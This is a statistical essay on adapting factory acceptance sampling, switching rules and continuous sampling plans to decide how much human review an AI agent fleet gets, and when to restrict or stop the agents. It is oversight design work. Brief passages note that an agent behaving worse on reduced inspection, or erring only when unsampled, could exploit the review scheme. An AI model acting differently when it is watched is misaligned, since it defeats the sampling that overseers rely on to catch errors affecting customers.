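# Allocating scarce human review across high-volume AI agent actions using quality control statistics

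## Sampling plans: judging a batch of actions from a few reviews

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running a command, editing a file, making a payment or sending a message. A company's agents can take far more actions than its staff can check. Factories faced the same problem with manufactured goods, and quality engineers developed sampling plans to deal with it.

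A sampling plan, written (n, c), is a rule for accepting or rejecting a batch of actions, meaning a set that reviewers judge together from one sample. Reviewers draw n actions at random from the batch and count the errors, which are actions that break a written review standard. They accept the batch if they find c errors or fewer and reject it otherwise.

The aim of a sampling plan is to decide whether a batch is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate how good it is, according to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards institute. Telling a 1% error rate from a 4% one takes far fewer reviews than estimating the rate to within a few tenths of a percentage point.

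### The curve behind a plan

Let p be the true error rate of the batch. If each reviewed action has the same probability p of being an error, independently of the others, the count of errors in the sample follows the binomial distribution, and

P(accept) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, c.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i actions out of n. When n is large and p small, the Poisson distribution gives nearly the same answer with less work:

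P(accept) ≈ Σ e⁻ⁿᵖ · (np)ⁱ / i!, over the same range.

The Poisson form depends only on the product np, the expected number of errors in the sample. Both formulas assume that errors are independent, which is their weak point because agents' errors often come in clusters.

Plotting P(accept) against p gives the plan's operating characteristic curve. An ideal curve would stay at 100% up to the worst tolerable error rate and then drop straight to zero. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* points out that only reviewing every action achieves this. When a plan reviews only a sample, the curve slopes down gradually, and many batches with error rates along the slope are accepted or rejected by chance.

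The acceptable quality level (AQL), near the top of the curve, is the worst long-run error rate that still counts as satisfactory. A plan should nearly always accept a batch with that error rate, and the chance that it rejects one is the producer's risk, α, conventionally about 5%. The limiting quality, near the bottom of the curve, is an error rate so high that the plan should rarely accept the batch. The chance that it does is the consumer's risk, β, conventionally about 10%. A company running its own agents bears both risks, false alarms (α) and missed bad batches (β).

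β is the probability that reviewers accept a bad batch. It is easily confused with the probability that an accepted batch is bad, which also depends on how often bad batches occur. If β is 10% and half of all batches are bad, roughly one in ten accepted batches is bad. If only one batch in a hundred is bad, that falls to about one in a thousand accepted batches.

### One day of actions as the batch

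Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, and the company treats each day as one batch. It could compute a plan from the formulas above, but most users of acceptance sampling have taken theirs from a table. The best-known tables are in the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), usually known as MIL-STD-105E. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* traces them to work by Army Ordnance, the Navy and a research group at Columbia University during and just after the Second World War. That work was combined in the first edition, published in 1950. The US military dropped the standard in 1995, but the civilian standards based on it kept the central tables. ISO published the third edition of the international version, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), this January.

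The document's scope extends beyond bullets to services, data, records and administrative procedures. Its "unit of product" may be an operation, so an agent's action easily qualifies.

The user picks an AQL and an inspection level, then looks up the batch size. At the usual level, II, a batch of 35,001 to 150,000 units has the code letter N, which means a sample of 500. For an AQL of 1%, the acceptance number is 10. *AQL calculation tables*, a help page for business software, prints both figures legibly, and its entry for a smaller batch matches the one that the textbook chapter retrieves with statistical software. So the company reviews 500 of its 100,000 actions, a sampling fraction f of 0.5%, and accepts the day if at most 10 are errors. The Poisson formula then gives this curve:

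| True error rate | Errors in the day's batch | Errors expected in the sample | Probability of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 500 | 2.5 | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 5 | 99% |
| 1.5% | 1,500 | 7.5 | 86% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 10 | 58% |
| 3% | 3,000 | 15 | 12% |
| 4% | 4,000 | 20 | 1% |

The exact binomial sum differs by less than half a percentage point anywhere in the table.

The 2% row shows that a day with twice the tolerated error rate passes more often than not, so an AQL of 1% is not a cutoff above which days fail. The plan's limiting quality, at a consumer's risk of 10%, is about 3.1%, which is the number to quote for what a single day's sample protects against. The tables favour the producer by design. They belong to a scheme in which repeated rejections trigger a stricter plan, so a process that stays at 2% will not keep the same odds of passing for long.

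A day's actions may also be the wrong batch if they come from several processes. ISO intends its plans for a series of batches from one producer using one production process, and calls for separate treatment where there are several. Agents doing ten different jobs count as ten processes. Suppose each process handles 10,000 actions a day, nine with an error rate of 0.5% and the tenth with 10%. The pooled rate is 1.45%, and the (500, 10) plan accepts the day's batch about 88% of the time, even though the tenth process has 1,000 errors. Judged alone, that process would get the plan (200, 5) from the same tables and would almost certainly fail. But ten such plans take 2,000 reviews a day instead of 500, so a company with few reviewers has to choose which processes to sample separately.

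### Why the size of the batch hardly matters

Many people expect that a bigger batch needs a proportionally bigger sample. It doesn't. The standard error of an error rate measured from a random sample is

√(p(1 − p)/n) · √((N − n)/(N − 1)),

where N is the batch size. The second factor is the only place where N appears, and it is close to 1 unless the sample takes up a good part of the batch. With p at 2% and n at 500, the standard error is 0.61 percentage points for a batch of 10,000, 0.62 for 100,000 and 0.63 for a million. To halve it, reviewers must check four times as many actions, whatever the batch size.

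In the military tables, the number of reviews rises slowly with batch size: 80 for a batch of 1,000, 500 for 100,000, and 1,250 for anything over half a million. A wrong decision about a large batch costs more, which justifies the extra reviews needed for a steeper curve. If the designer instead keeps the protection roughly fixed, the sample size changes little. The Department of Defense's *Double Sampling Plan* (1991) is designed to give 90% confidence of rejecting batches with 10% or more defectives. Its first sample is 34 for batches of 401 to 10,000 and only 52 for batches above 100,000.

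Reviewing a flat 5% of actions checks too few in small batches and too many in large ones. A batch of 100 actions gets five reviews, and if a tenth of the actions were errors, reviewers would find none of them 59% of the time. A batch of 100,000 gets 5,000 reviews, ten times the table's sample size. tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, an engineer's argument for applying these tables to agent fleets, rightly objects to flat percentages but gets the direction backwards, claiming that they over-inspect small batches and under-inspect large ones.

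### Getting the same protection from fewer reviews

A single plan makes reviewers finish all n reviews even when the answer is obvious after the first hundred. Double sampling lets them stop halfway. They draw a first sample, accept if it is clean enough, reject if it is bad enough, and draw a second sample only when the result falls in between. The average number of reviews is then

n₁ + n₂ · P(first sample is inconclusive).

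*Attribute Sampling Plans* gives an example with a batch of 1,000 items. The single plan (134, 3) reviews 134 items and accepts the batch if at most 3 have errors. It accepts 97% of batches with a 1% error rate and 8% of batches with a 5% rate. A double plan reviews 88 items, then another 88 if the first sample is inconclusive. It accepts slightly more batches at a 1% error rate and the same share at 5%, and at 1% it needs about 106 reviews on average.

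For the company with 100,000 actions a day, a close match to (500, 10) uses two samples of 315. Reviewers accept the batch if the first sample has five or fewer errors and reject it if there are nine or more. Otherwise, they review the second sample and accept the batch if the two samples together have at most 12 errors. On a day with 1% errors, this plan requires about 345 reviews on average, nearly a third fewer than 500. At 2%, the first sample is often inconclusive, so the average rises to about 446.

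Sequential sampling extends the idea by having reviewers decide after every action whether to stop. The standard method is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The user chooses a good error rate p₀ and a bad one p₁, and the reviewers keep a running score. Each error adds ln(p₁/p₀) to the score, and each correct action adds ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), a small negative number. The reviewers accept the batch when the score falls to ln(β/(1 − α)) and reject it when the score rises to ln((1 − β)/α).

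With p₀ = 1%, p₁ = 3%, α = 5% and β = 10%, each error adds 1.10 to the score and each correct action subtracts 0.02. Reviewers accept the batch if the score falls to −2.25 and reject it if the score rises to +2.89. If they find no errors, they can accept after 111 actions. Each error adds about 54 to the number of correct actions needed for acceptance, and three errors in the first 22 reviews lead to rejection. By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 216 reviews on average when the true error rate is 1% and about 181 when it is 3%. A single sampling plan with the same two risks needs about 390.

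The savings shrink when the true rate is between the two named rates. Near 1.8%, the average rises to about 290 reviews, and some runs can go on much longer, so it is sensible to set a cap. Sequential sampling also takes more administration, which is why factories often stayed with single plans. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the example of microbiological food tests, which take two or three days each and make waiting for a second sample impractical. Reviewing agent actions seems a much better fit, because the log is already digital, a program can pick the next random action, and the verdict often takes minutes. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2005) supplies ready-made sequential plans and lists records and administrative procedures among their uses.

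### The nearest tests so far

The closest thing to a trial on this kind of work comes from data annotation, where people label text or images to train models and experts check some of the labels. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) studied how many labels the experts need to check. They compared acceptance sampling with the more familiar approach of estimating the error rate with a confidence interval of a chosen width.

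Their main result is an analytic calculation of the average number of checks needed for a batch of 1,000 labels under a strict regime (accept at 1% errors, reject at 3%) and a relaxed one (2% and 5%). Sequential sampling with a cap needed the fewest checks, about half as many as the confidence interval required. Without early stopping, double sampling typically needed at least as many checks as single sampling.

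They then ran each method 1,000 times on two published datasets with known labelling errors. In CoNLL 2003, a collection of sentences with names marked, 6.4% of the sentences contained an error. In IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled by sentiment, 2.0% of the labels were wrong. The average numbers of checks were:

| Dataset and regime | Single plan | Sequential, capped | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
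| CoNLL 2003, strict | 585 | 92 | 803 |
| CoNLL 2003, relaxed | 278 | 98 | 288 |
| IMDB, strict | 682 | 462 | 992 |
| IMDB, relaxed | 305 | 155 | 260 |

The confidence-interval column is based on an assumed error rate at the acceptable level; assuming the worse level raises every figure in it. Sequential sampling very quickly rejected data that were plainly bad, as in CoNLL. When the true error rate lay between the two thresholds, as with IMDB under the strict regime, verdicts were split between acceptance and rejection, and fewer checks were saved. For IMDB under the relaxed regime, the single plan needed more checks than the confidence interval, and sequential sampling without a cap needed 620.

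The arithmetic carries over completely to agent actions because it doesn't depend on what the items are. The headline saving is less solid because it depends on how narrow an interval one asks for, and an interval also provides an estimate, which acceptance sampling doesn't. The simulations treated the published corrections as the truth, so no simulated expert ever missed an error. Klie and colleagues also list as a limitation that they did not run the method in a live annotation project.

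Published work on agents seems to contain only arguments and calculations so far. *AgentAssay* (2026), a proposal for testing whether a new version of an agent has got worse, applies Wald's test to repeated trials. In its example, telling a 90% pass rate from an 80% one takes about 109 trials with a fixed sample. With Wald's test, the expected number is 52 if the agent is fine and 34 if it has regressed. The 34 looks too low, because Wald's approximation with the same inputs gives about 54 in either case. That is a saving of about half, in line with the annotation results. An engineer can also rerun these trials at will before release, which is an easier setting than a stream of actions with real effects.

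### What it means to reject actions that have already happened

A warehouse can send back a rejected batch of goods. MIL-STD-105E requires the contractor to keep each batch intact in storage, which presumes that the batch can still be returned. An agent's actions have usually taken effect before anyone draws a sample, so a sampling plan for them needs to define what happens when a batch is rejected. Otherwise, the plan only reports that the batch was bad.

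Full re-review is the traditional answer. Reviewers check every remaining action in the rejected batch and put right whatever is wrong. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes this for completed administrative work, which is probably the best precedent for agents. Quality engineers measure the result as average outgoing quality, the error rate that remains once accepted batches have passed through and rejected ones have been cleaned:

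AOQ = P(accept) · p · (N − n)/N.

The average share of actions that remain errors after review has a ceiling, however badly the agents behave, because there are few errors to begin with when p is low, and reviewers reject and clean most batches when p is high. For (500, 10) and 100,000 actions, the ceiling is about 1.3%, which occurs when the incoming error rate is around 1.6%.

The average number of reviews per batch is n + (1 − P(accept)) · (N − n). On days with a 1% error rate, it is about 1,800, more than three times the planned 500, because even a rare false alarm requires reviewing the whole batch. On days with a 2% error rate, it is about 42,000. A team that can manage 500 reviews a day would need 199 days to finish one rejected batch. tianpan.co recommends reviewing the full batch and auditing the workflow's recent merged output, which is reasonable for the forty code changes in its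 example but impractical at this scale. The formula also assumes that reviewers can repair every error they find. When actions can't be undone, the outgoing error rate is the same as the incoming rate.

Rolling back the whole batch avoids having to review each action. If the actions were file edits under version control, the company can restore the previous day's state without knowing which edits were wrong. But at a 3% error rate, this discards 97,000 good actions to remove 3,000 bad ones, along with any later work that depended on them. Rollback doesn't help with sent messages, and it sometimes helps little with payments.

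Stopping the agent only prevents future errors, but it may be the most useful of these responses. Under a well-suited procedure in the Department of Defense standard, inspectors may sample a batch while it is still in production, and if they reach the rejection number early, they reject the part already made. The producer must then find and correct the cause before starting a new batch. Suppose reviewers spread 500 reviews evenly over the day, one for every 200 actions, and stop the agent at the eleventh error. If the error rate has jumped to 10%, the eleventh error arrives on average after 110 reviews, or 22,000 actions. At 4%, it arrives after an average of 55,000 actions. That is still a lot of damage, but less than if the sample were judged only at the end of the day.

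Where the work allows it, the company can also hold a batch of actions until reviewers have checked a sample. Code changes can wait to be merged, outgoing emails can sit in a queue, and many payments already go out in daily runs. The company can then stop a rejected batch before release, as with a rejected lot of bullets. This delays the actions, however, and some agents are useful only because they act immediately.

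### Does an AQL license errors?

MIL-STD-105E addresses the objection that setting an AQL of 1% implies that 1% defective is fine. Under clause 4.4.2, choosing an AQL "shall not imply that the contractor has the right to supply any defective unit". The opening clause adds that words like "acceptable" do not commit the government to accepting any product. When ASQ, the American quality society, later revised the civilian version, it renamed the acceptable quality level the "acceptance quality limit" and rewrote its definition.

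The clause lets a buyer send back a bad part found in an accepted batch, but it doesn't change the curve, so the objection is right in a practical sense. On a day with exactly 1% errors, the plan accepts the batch 99 times in 100, reviewers see about five errors, and about 995 others go through unseen. An agent team with a 0.9% error rate will almost never have a batch rejected, so the plan puts no pressure on it to reach 0.5%.

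The contract clause also has force because a separate buyer can complain, and a company inspecting its own agents has no such buyer. The people harmed by an accepted error may instead be customers who never agreed to the AQL and have never heard of it. The company can at least correct every error its reviewers find, whether or not the batch passes. It can also set different AQLs for different kinds of error, which the standard expressly allows. A 4% AQL is defensible for clumsy wording in internal notes, but the AQL for refunds sent to the wrong account has to be far lower. The lowest AQL in the tables is 0.01%, and at 100,000 actions a day, ten wrong refunds a day would still count as satisfactory under it.

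## Switching rules: when to review more, less, or stop the agent

On its own, the plan (500, 10) accepts most days that have a 2% error rate. The switching rules published with the tables give better protection over a run of days. Reviewers use their verdicts on recent batches to decide how strictly to judge the next one, and they stop accepting batches altogether if rejections continue.

### The rules in MIL-STD-105E

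The Department of Defense standard has three grades of inspection and starts at the middle one, normal. For the company with 100,000 actions a day, normal inspection is the plan (500, 10). Tightened inspection keeps the 500 reviews but lowers the acceptance number to 8. Reduced inspection cuts the sample to 200. Reviewers move between the grades as follows:

- Normal to tightened: they have rejected two out of five or fewer consecutive batches.
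- Tightened to normal: they have accepted five batches in a row.
- Normal to reduced: they have accepted ten batches in a row on normal inspection, and three further conditions hold. The errors in those ten samples add up to no more than a limit given in a table, production is steady, and reduced inspection seems desirable.
- Reduced to normal: they reject a batch, production becomes irregular or delayed, or other conditions warrant the change.
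- Tightened to a stop: the rejections during one spell of tightened inspection reach five. Sampling may resume only after corrective action, and it restarts on the tightened plan.

Reduced inspection also has a gap between its acceptance and rejection limits. With a sample of 200, a batch passes with five or fewer errors and fails with eight or more. With six or seven, it passes, but the next batch returns to normal inspection. ISO removed this gap in 1999.

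Only the first verdict on a batch counts, so a team can't improve its record by repairing a rejected batch and resubmitting it. But at a 1.5% error rate, it still has about a 13% chance of passing the next five batches on tightened inspection by luck. A later military standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, guards against this by allowing a return to normal inspection only when someone has also corrected the cause of the errors. That seems a sensible addition for agents, whose faults often have an identifiable cause, such as a changed prompt or a broken tool.

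The rules apply separately to each class of error, so an agent might be on reduced inspection for clumsy wording and tightened inspection for refund errors.

### Turning the grades into permissions

Factory switching rules change only the inspection, but a company can also change what its agents are allowed to do. In the table below, the first three review loads come from the military tables, and the permissions are one possible choice.

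| State | Reviews a day | What the agents may do |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced | 200 | All routine work without approval |
| Normal | 500, at most 10 errors | Routine work, but a person approves large payments and deletions |
| Tightened | 500, at most 8 errors | Only actions that someone can undo; the rest wait for approval |
| Stopped | Every action, if the agents run at all | Drafting only; a person carries out each step |

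Tightened inspection takes no more sampling than normal inspection, since a lower acceptance number makes it stricter. But the approvals in the third row are extra work, and the company has to find people to do them.

The stop rule needs the most careful adaptation. Under the standard, a stop discontinues the acceptance procedure. In a factory, the buyer then no longer accepts goods based on a sample, so deliveries cease. But agents' actions take effect without anyone accepting them, so a company that copied the rule literally would stop reviewing and leave the agents running. Its version of the rule has to withdraw the agents' permission to act.

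ISO says its scheme is meant to put "economic and psychological pressure" on a supplier to keep quality up. An agent has no revenue to lose when reviewers reject a batch, but the pressure can still work on the people who configure the agent and want it to finish its tasks, if they are the ones who lose throughput. Such a team fits the standard's idea of a supplier. *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (Vandenbemden, 2026) notes that "supplier" in the new edition's switching table covers internal suppliers who pass products from one process to another.

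With daily batches, the rules take at least seven days to go from normal inspection to a stop, because they require two rejected batches and then five more. At a 10% error rate, the agents would make 70,000 errors in that time. Stopping the agents as soon as the day's sample contains an eleventh error protects far better against a sudden, large rise in the error rate. Switching rules are more useful when the error rate stays moderately too high for weeks. Control charts can detect a gradual rise sooner than decisions to accept or reject each batch.

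### ISO's switching score

ISO's 1999 edition kept most of these rules but changed how to qualify for reduced inspection. IFS's *Acceptance Sampling*, a help page for business software, describes the new procedure. After each batch on normal inspection, the program checks whether the batch would also have passed with the AQL one step tighter. If so, it adds 3 to a switching score, and otherwise it resets the score to zero. Reduced inspection becomes available at 30 points, which takes ten such passes in a row. For plans with an acceptance number of 0 or 1, the program skips the tighter check and adds 2 for each accepted batch, so reaching 30 takes fifteen in a row.

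For the (500, 10) plan, the next tighter AQL is 0.65%, with an acceptance number of 7. A day with eight errors in the sample therefore passes but resets the score to zero. Under the military rule, only the total over ten accepted batches matters, so several days with very few errors can make up for a poor one. By the Poisson formula, agents with a 0.5% error rate reach 30 points after about 10 days on average, and agents at exactly 1% after about 24. So agents don't have to be much better than the AQL to qualify for reduced inspection.

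The 2026 edition of the ISO standard also allows reviewers to skip randomly chosen batches after consistently good results. IFS gives the rules from ISO's older, separate standard for skipping. Under those rules, a product qualifies if it has ten accepted batches in a row and earns 50 points on a stricter score within 20 batches. After a poor result, reviewers inspect every batch again, and the product has six batches in which to requalify.

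Skipping suits work where each inspection has a high fixed cost, such as a trip to a supplier's plant, but opening an agent's log takes almost no effort. A company could skip four days in five and review 500 actions on the fifth, or review 100 every day for the same effort. If the error rate jumped to 10%, the daily sample would contain about ten errors on the first day, while a company that skipped days might see none for four days.

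### How long a bad process survives

If the error rate stays constant, the scheme is a Markov chain, meaning it moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Each state consists of the grade of inspection and any part of the recent record that the rules use, such as "normal, with the last rejection two batches ago".

Let q be the probability that reviewers reject a batch on normal inspection. They wait 1/q batches on average for a first rejection. A second rejection among the next four batches triggers tightened inspection, and the probability of this is 1 − (1 − q)⁴. Otherwise the first rejection drops out of the five-batch window and the count begins again. The average number of batches before tightened inspection is therefore

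(1/q) · (1 + 1/(1 − (1 − q)⁴)).

Let t be the probability that reviewers accept a batch on tightened inspection. The probability that they accept five in a row is t⁵, and each rejection restarts the count of acceptances. The agent is stopped if reviewers reject five batches in total before accepting five in a row. The probability of this is (1 − t⁵)⁵.

For the company's plans, leaving reduced inspection aside, this gives:

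| True error rate | Average days until tightened | Chance that a tightened spell ends in a stop | Average days until a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,400 | 0.2% | over 600,000 |
| 1.5% | 23 | 51% | 66 |
| 2% | 5 | 98% | 13 |
| 3% | 2 | nearly 100% | 7 |

The rules almost never stop agents whose error rate is at the AQL. They stop agents with a 2% error rate within about two weeks, but those agents still make about 26,000 errors first. Agents with a 1.5% error rate make about 99,000 errors before the rules stop them, because detection can take much longer.

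Reduced inspection adds to the delay. Suppose the agents have qualified for a reduced sample of 200 and their error rate then rises to 2%. Each day's sample has a 79% chance of containing five errors or fewer, which is too few to restore normal inspection. The return to normal inspection therefore takes nearly five days on average, and the agents are stopped after about 17 days instead of 13. An agent that behaved worse whenever it was on reduced inspection could exploit this delay.

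Brown and Rutemiller (1974), in *Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes*, modeled the whole scheme with linked Markov chains, one for each grade. Their results for an AQL of 1% include a sample of 125 under normal inspection, which the standard prescribes for batches of 1,201 to 3,200. That batch size would suit a smaller team of agents.

| True error rate | Average sample | Batches rejected | Average batches until inspection stops |
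|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 68 | 0.1% | 7 million |
| 1% | 117 | 3.7% | 1,314 |
| 1.25% | 123 | 8.6% | 205 |
| 1.5% | 125 | 16% | 67 |
| 2% | 125 | 35% | 23 |

The reduced sample under this plan is 50. Agents with half the tolerated error rate have an average sample of 68, so about three-quarters of their batches get reduced inspection, which saves 46% of the reviews. At an error rate of exactly 1%, the average is 117, so only about one batch in nine gets the smaller sample.

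These figures use the stopping rule from the earlier edition, MIL-STD-105D, which ended sampling after ten consecutive batches on tightened inspection. That rule could stop a process after eight acceptances and two rejections if no five acceptances came in a row. Under the 105E rule of five rejections, the same calculation gives roughly 7,000 batches before a false stop at 1%, and 25 batches at 2%. So the newer rule prevents most false stops and stops a bad process almost as quickly.

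Brown and Rutemiller calculated the cost of the scheme, including the cost of each stop. In one example, batches of 100 items have an error rate of 4%, equal to the AQL. Checking an item costs $1.80 in a sample and $1.20 in a full check, and an error costs $10 to fix if inspectors find it and $30 if it surfaces later. Sampling with switching costs $1.36 an item, against $1.60 for checking everything. But at those prices, no inspection would cost only $1.20 an item, which is 4% of $30, so sampling is worth paying for only as insurance against a rise in the error rate. An agent's wrong payment may cost far more than $30 to correct, which would strengthen the case for review.

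### Dodge's plan for a stream without batches

A day is an arbitrary batch, since agents' actions arrive in a continuous stream. In 1943, the statistician Harold Dodge published a plan for production lines that dispenses with batches. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, reviews it along with its many descendants, and ASTM (2011), a standards organisation, has a standard for continuous sampling. Dodge's plan has two steps:

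1. Review every action until i actions in a row are clean.
2. Then review a random fraction f of the actions. When a reviewer finds an error, go back to step 1.

What share of actions does this plan make people review in the long run? Let p be the error rate, and assume that errors are independent. The full-review phase ends with the first run of i clean actions. If Eᵢ is the average number of actions this takes, then Eᵢ = (Eᵢ₋₁ + 1)/(1 − p), because reviewers first need a run of i − 1, then look at one more action, and start again if it is an error. Solving this from E₀ = 0 gives the average length of the full-review phase,

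u = (1 − (1 − p)ⁱ) / (p(1 − p)ⁱ).

In the sampling phase, each action has probability fp of being both reviewed and an error, so the phase lasts v = 1/(fp) actions on average. Over one full cycle, reviewers check u + fv actions out of u + v. Substituting and simplifying gives the average fraction reviewed:

F = (u + fv)/(u + v) = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ).

With no errors, F equals f. As p rises, (1 − p)ⁱ shrinks towards zero and F climbs towards 1. With f = 0.5% and i = 300, the results for 100,000 actions a day are:

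| True error rate | Share reviewed | Reviews a day | Actions a day that 500 reviews can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.67% | 670 | 74,000 |
| 0.5% | 2.2% | 2,200 | 23,000 |
| 1% | 9.3% | 9,300 | 5,400 |
| 2% | 68% | 68,000 | 730 |
| 3% | 98% | 98,000 | 510 |

The steep rise comes from changes in the lengths of the two phases. At 0.1%, full review lasts about 350 actions, close to the minimum of 300, and light sampling then lasts 200,000. At 2%, a clean run of 300 is so rare that full review lasts about 21,400 actions, and the sampling that follows lasts only 10,000.

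If reviewers correct every error they find, the share of actions that remain errors is p(1 − F). This share peaks at about 1.04%, when the incoming error rate is around 1.4%. That ceiling assumes a constant error rate. Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that Dodge's plan guarantees a limit even without this assumption. Hryniewicz gives that limit as (1/f − 1)/(1/f + i), which is 39.8% for these settings. Reaching it would require a process that makes no errors under full review and only errors under sampling, which Hryniewicz calls an "evil demon".

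A more realistic case is a process that runs well and then suddenly gets worse. When reviewers sample one action in 200, they miss 199 errors on average for every one they find, whatever the error rate. A criterion that Hryniewicz takes from the statistician Frederick Hillier limits the errors before full review begins to about 190 more than the 1.04% ceiling allows. That is far fewer than thousands of errors over several days, but the limit holds only if the agents wait for the reviewers as soon as full review begins.

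An error found during sampling is also evidence about the unreviewed actions near it. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, studied other ways to respond to such an error. In one version that Hryniewicz describes, reviewers check the whole segment of 1/f actions in which they found the error. For critical defects, *MIL-STD-1916* similarly requires inspecting everything since the last conforming unit. At one review per 200 actions, this takes about 200 reviews, which is a small effort when the error is serious. The standard also requires a return to full review after an interruption of more than three operating days or a change in the product's configuration. For agents, the obvious equivalent of a configuration change would be a model update.

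### Why demand for review surges

Under this plan, a team that can do 500 reviews a day can only just cover 100,000 daily actions if none of them contain errors. The team is too small at an error rate of 0.1%, and would need to be almost twenty times larger at 1%. The plan's early users knew about this problem, as Bell Labs' 1958 paper *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* shows.

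A cleverer plan can only soften the surge. Suppose the company wants at most a share A of all actions to remain errors after review. If reviewers have no hint about where the errors are, the unreviewed actions contain errors at rate p, so p(1 − F) can't exceed A, and therefore

F ≥ 1 − A/p.

With incoming errors at 2% and a target of 1%, people must review at least half of all actions (50,000 a day). At 4%, they must review at least three-quarters. The same minimums apply if people re-review whole rejected batches. The company can reduce the required review by lowering the incoming error rate, accepting a higher target error rate, using automated scores to find the errors, or having the agents do less.

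Slowing the agents reduces review work far more under a continuous plan than under batch sampling. The batch tables require 500 reviews whether the agents take 40,000 actions a day or 150,000. Under Dodge's continuous plan, reviewers check a share of the actions, so halving the actions halves the reviews. The last column of the table above shows how far a review team of fixed size would have to slow the agents. At a 2% error rate, the agents could take only 730 actions a day, less than 1% of their usual volume.

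### Ways to slow or pause the agents

The simplest method is to hold each action until someone has reviewed it, which limits agents to the reviewers' pace during full review. With 500 reviews a day, the full-review phase lasts less than a day on average at an error rate of 0.1%, about four days at 1%, and about 43 days at 2%. Somewhere between 1% and 2%, the slowdown effectively becomes a stop that nobody decided on, and reviewers spend weeks checking the output of agents that need repair.

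With a limit on the full-review phase, the company can decide when to switch the agents off. Suppose it allows 1,000 reviews, or two days' work, for the agents to achieve 300 clean actions in a row, and switches them off for repair if they fail. Agents with a 0.1% error rate succeed 99.8% of the time. The success rate falls to 80% at an error rate of 0.5%, 36% at 1% and under 4% at 2%. This is roughly the five-rejection rule applied to a continuous stream, and it caps the review work in advance. Hryniewicz describes a related plan by the statistician Yuri Belyaev, in which each error found during full review adds another i to the clean actions still required. If the error rate is above 1/i (2% when i = 50), agents under that plan eventually get stuck in full review permanently.

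Pausing only the process at fault usually does the least harm. In the earlier example, nine of ten equal processes have a 0.5% error rate and one has a 10% error rate. If the company runs Dodge's plan on the mixed stream, it needs about 28,700 reviews a day at the pooled error rate of 1.45%. If it runs the plan on each process separately and pauses the bad one, the other nine need about 2,000 reviews a day and 90% of the work continues. That is still four times what the team can do, so the healthy processes would have to slow down too, though much less. Separate plans also require more review at the start, because each new process has to produce its own 300 clean actions under full review.

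Another option is to make the switch to full review less abrupt. Hryniewicz calls the return to full review after a single error the weakest point of Dodge's plan. In 1951, Dodge and Mary Torrey proposed CSP-2, which returns to full review only if a second error turns up within k sampled actions of the first. In 1955, Lieberman and Herbert Solomon proposed plans with several levels of review, where reviewers move one level at a time. The table compares both with Dodge's original plan. CSP-2 uses k = 300 and otherwise has the same settings as the original. The multi-level plan reviews 100%, 20%, 4% or 0.8% of actions and requires 100 clean reviews before each step down.

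| Plan | Reviews a day at 0.1% | At 1% | At 2% | Highest average share of errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge's original | 670 | 9,300 | 68,000 | 1.04% |
| CSP-2 | 540 | 5,000 | 52,000 | 1.22% |
| Four levels | 880 | 5,800 | 42,000 | 1.23% |

Both alternatives save reviews when the error rate is high, partly by letting more errors through. If the error rate jumps to 10% during light sampling, Dodge's plan starts full review after about 2,000 actions on average and CSP-2 after about 4,000. The four-level plan takes about 1,550, because its lightest level reviews 0.8% of actions instead of 0.5% and each error raises the sampling rate. For agents, the multi-level plan looks like the better compromise, since each level can also have its own permissions. Dodge and Torrey tried to fix CSP-2's slow response with CSP-3, which has reviewers check the next four actions after any error found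 in sampling. This works well if errors come in bursts, but if they are independent and the rate is 10%, those four checks find another error only 34% of the time.

*A Sequential Inspection Plan for Quality Control* (Girshick, 1954) describes a plan that limits the amount of full review. The statistician Meyer Girshick designed it for card-punch operators at the US Census Bureau, whose work of entering records one after another was similar to that of many agents. Checkers sampled one card in 20 until they had found 16 errors. If that took at least 400 sampled cards, the operator moved to a lighter rate of one in 50. If it took fewer, the checkers fully inspected 20 cards for each sample short of 400, then went back to sampling. For example, an operator who reached 16 errors after 250 samples was 150 short, so the checkers fully inspected 3,000 cards.

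The manager of such a scheme knows how many extra cards need review as soon as the extra review begins, and under the stricter rate that number can never exceed 7,680. Girshick's proof limits the average share of errors left to 3.8% even when the error rate is unstable, which Dodge's plan can't guarantee. The target has to be looser, however, because a limit of 1% with one review per 200 actions would again require full-review blocks of tens of thousands of actions. Girshick also warned that large-scale full inspection usually becomes careless, which is another reason to slow the agents instead of asking a small team to work faster.

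Pausing an agent can also cause problems. An agent stopped partway through a task may have charged a customer without placing the order, or changed one of two files that have to match. Refusing new tasks and letting the current ones finish under full review is usually safer, unless the errors are severe enough to justify an immediate halt. Tasks also pile up during a pause, and releasing them all at once brings far more actions than usual while the agents are still under full review. The company can avoid this by restarting with a small share of the normal workload and raising it as clean reviews accumulate.

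## Control charts: detecting drift in an error rate

Suppose reviewers find eight errors in their 500 reviews every day for ten days. Under the plan (500, 10), all ten batches pass, so the switching rules never trigger tightened inspection. But agents with a steady 1% error rate would produce 80 or more errors in 5,000 reviews less than once in ten thousand tries, so the process has very probably got worse.

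A control chart detects drift in an error rate by combining evidence from successive samples, and it signals when the process has probably changed. After a rejected batch, the company has past actions to check or undo, whereas after a signal, engineers need to find out what happened to the agents.

### Common and special causes

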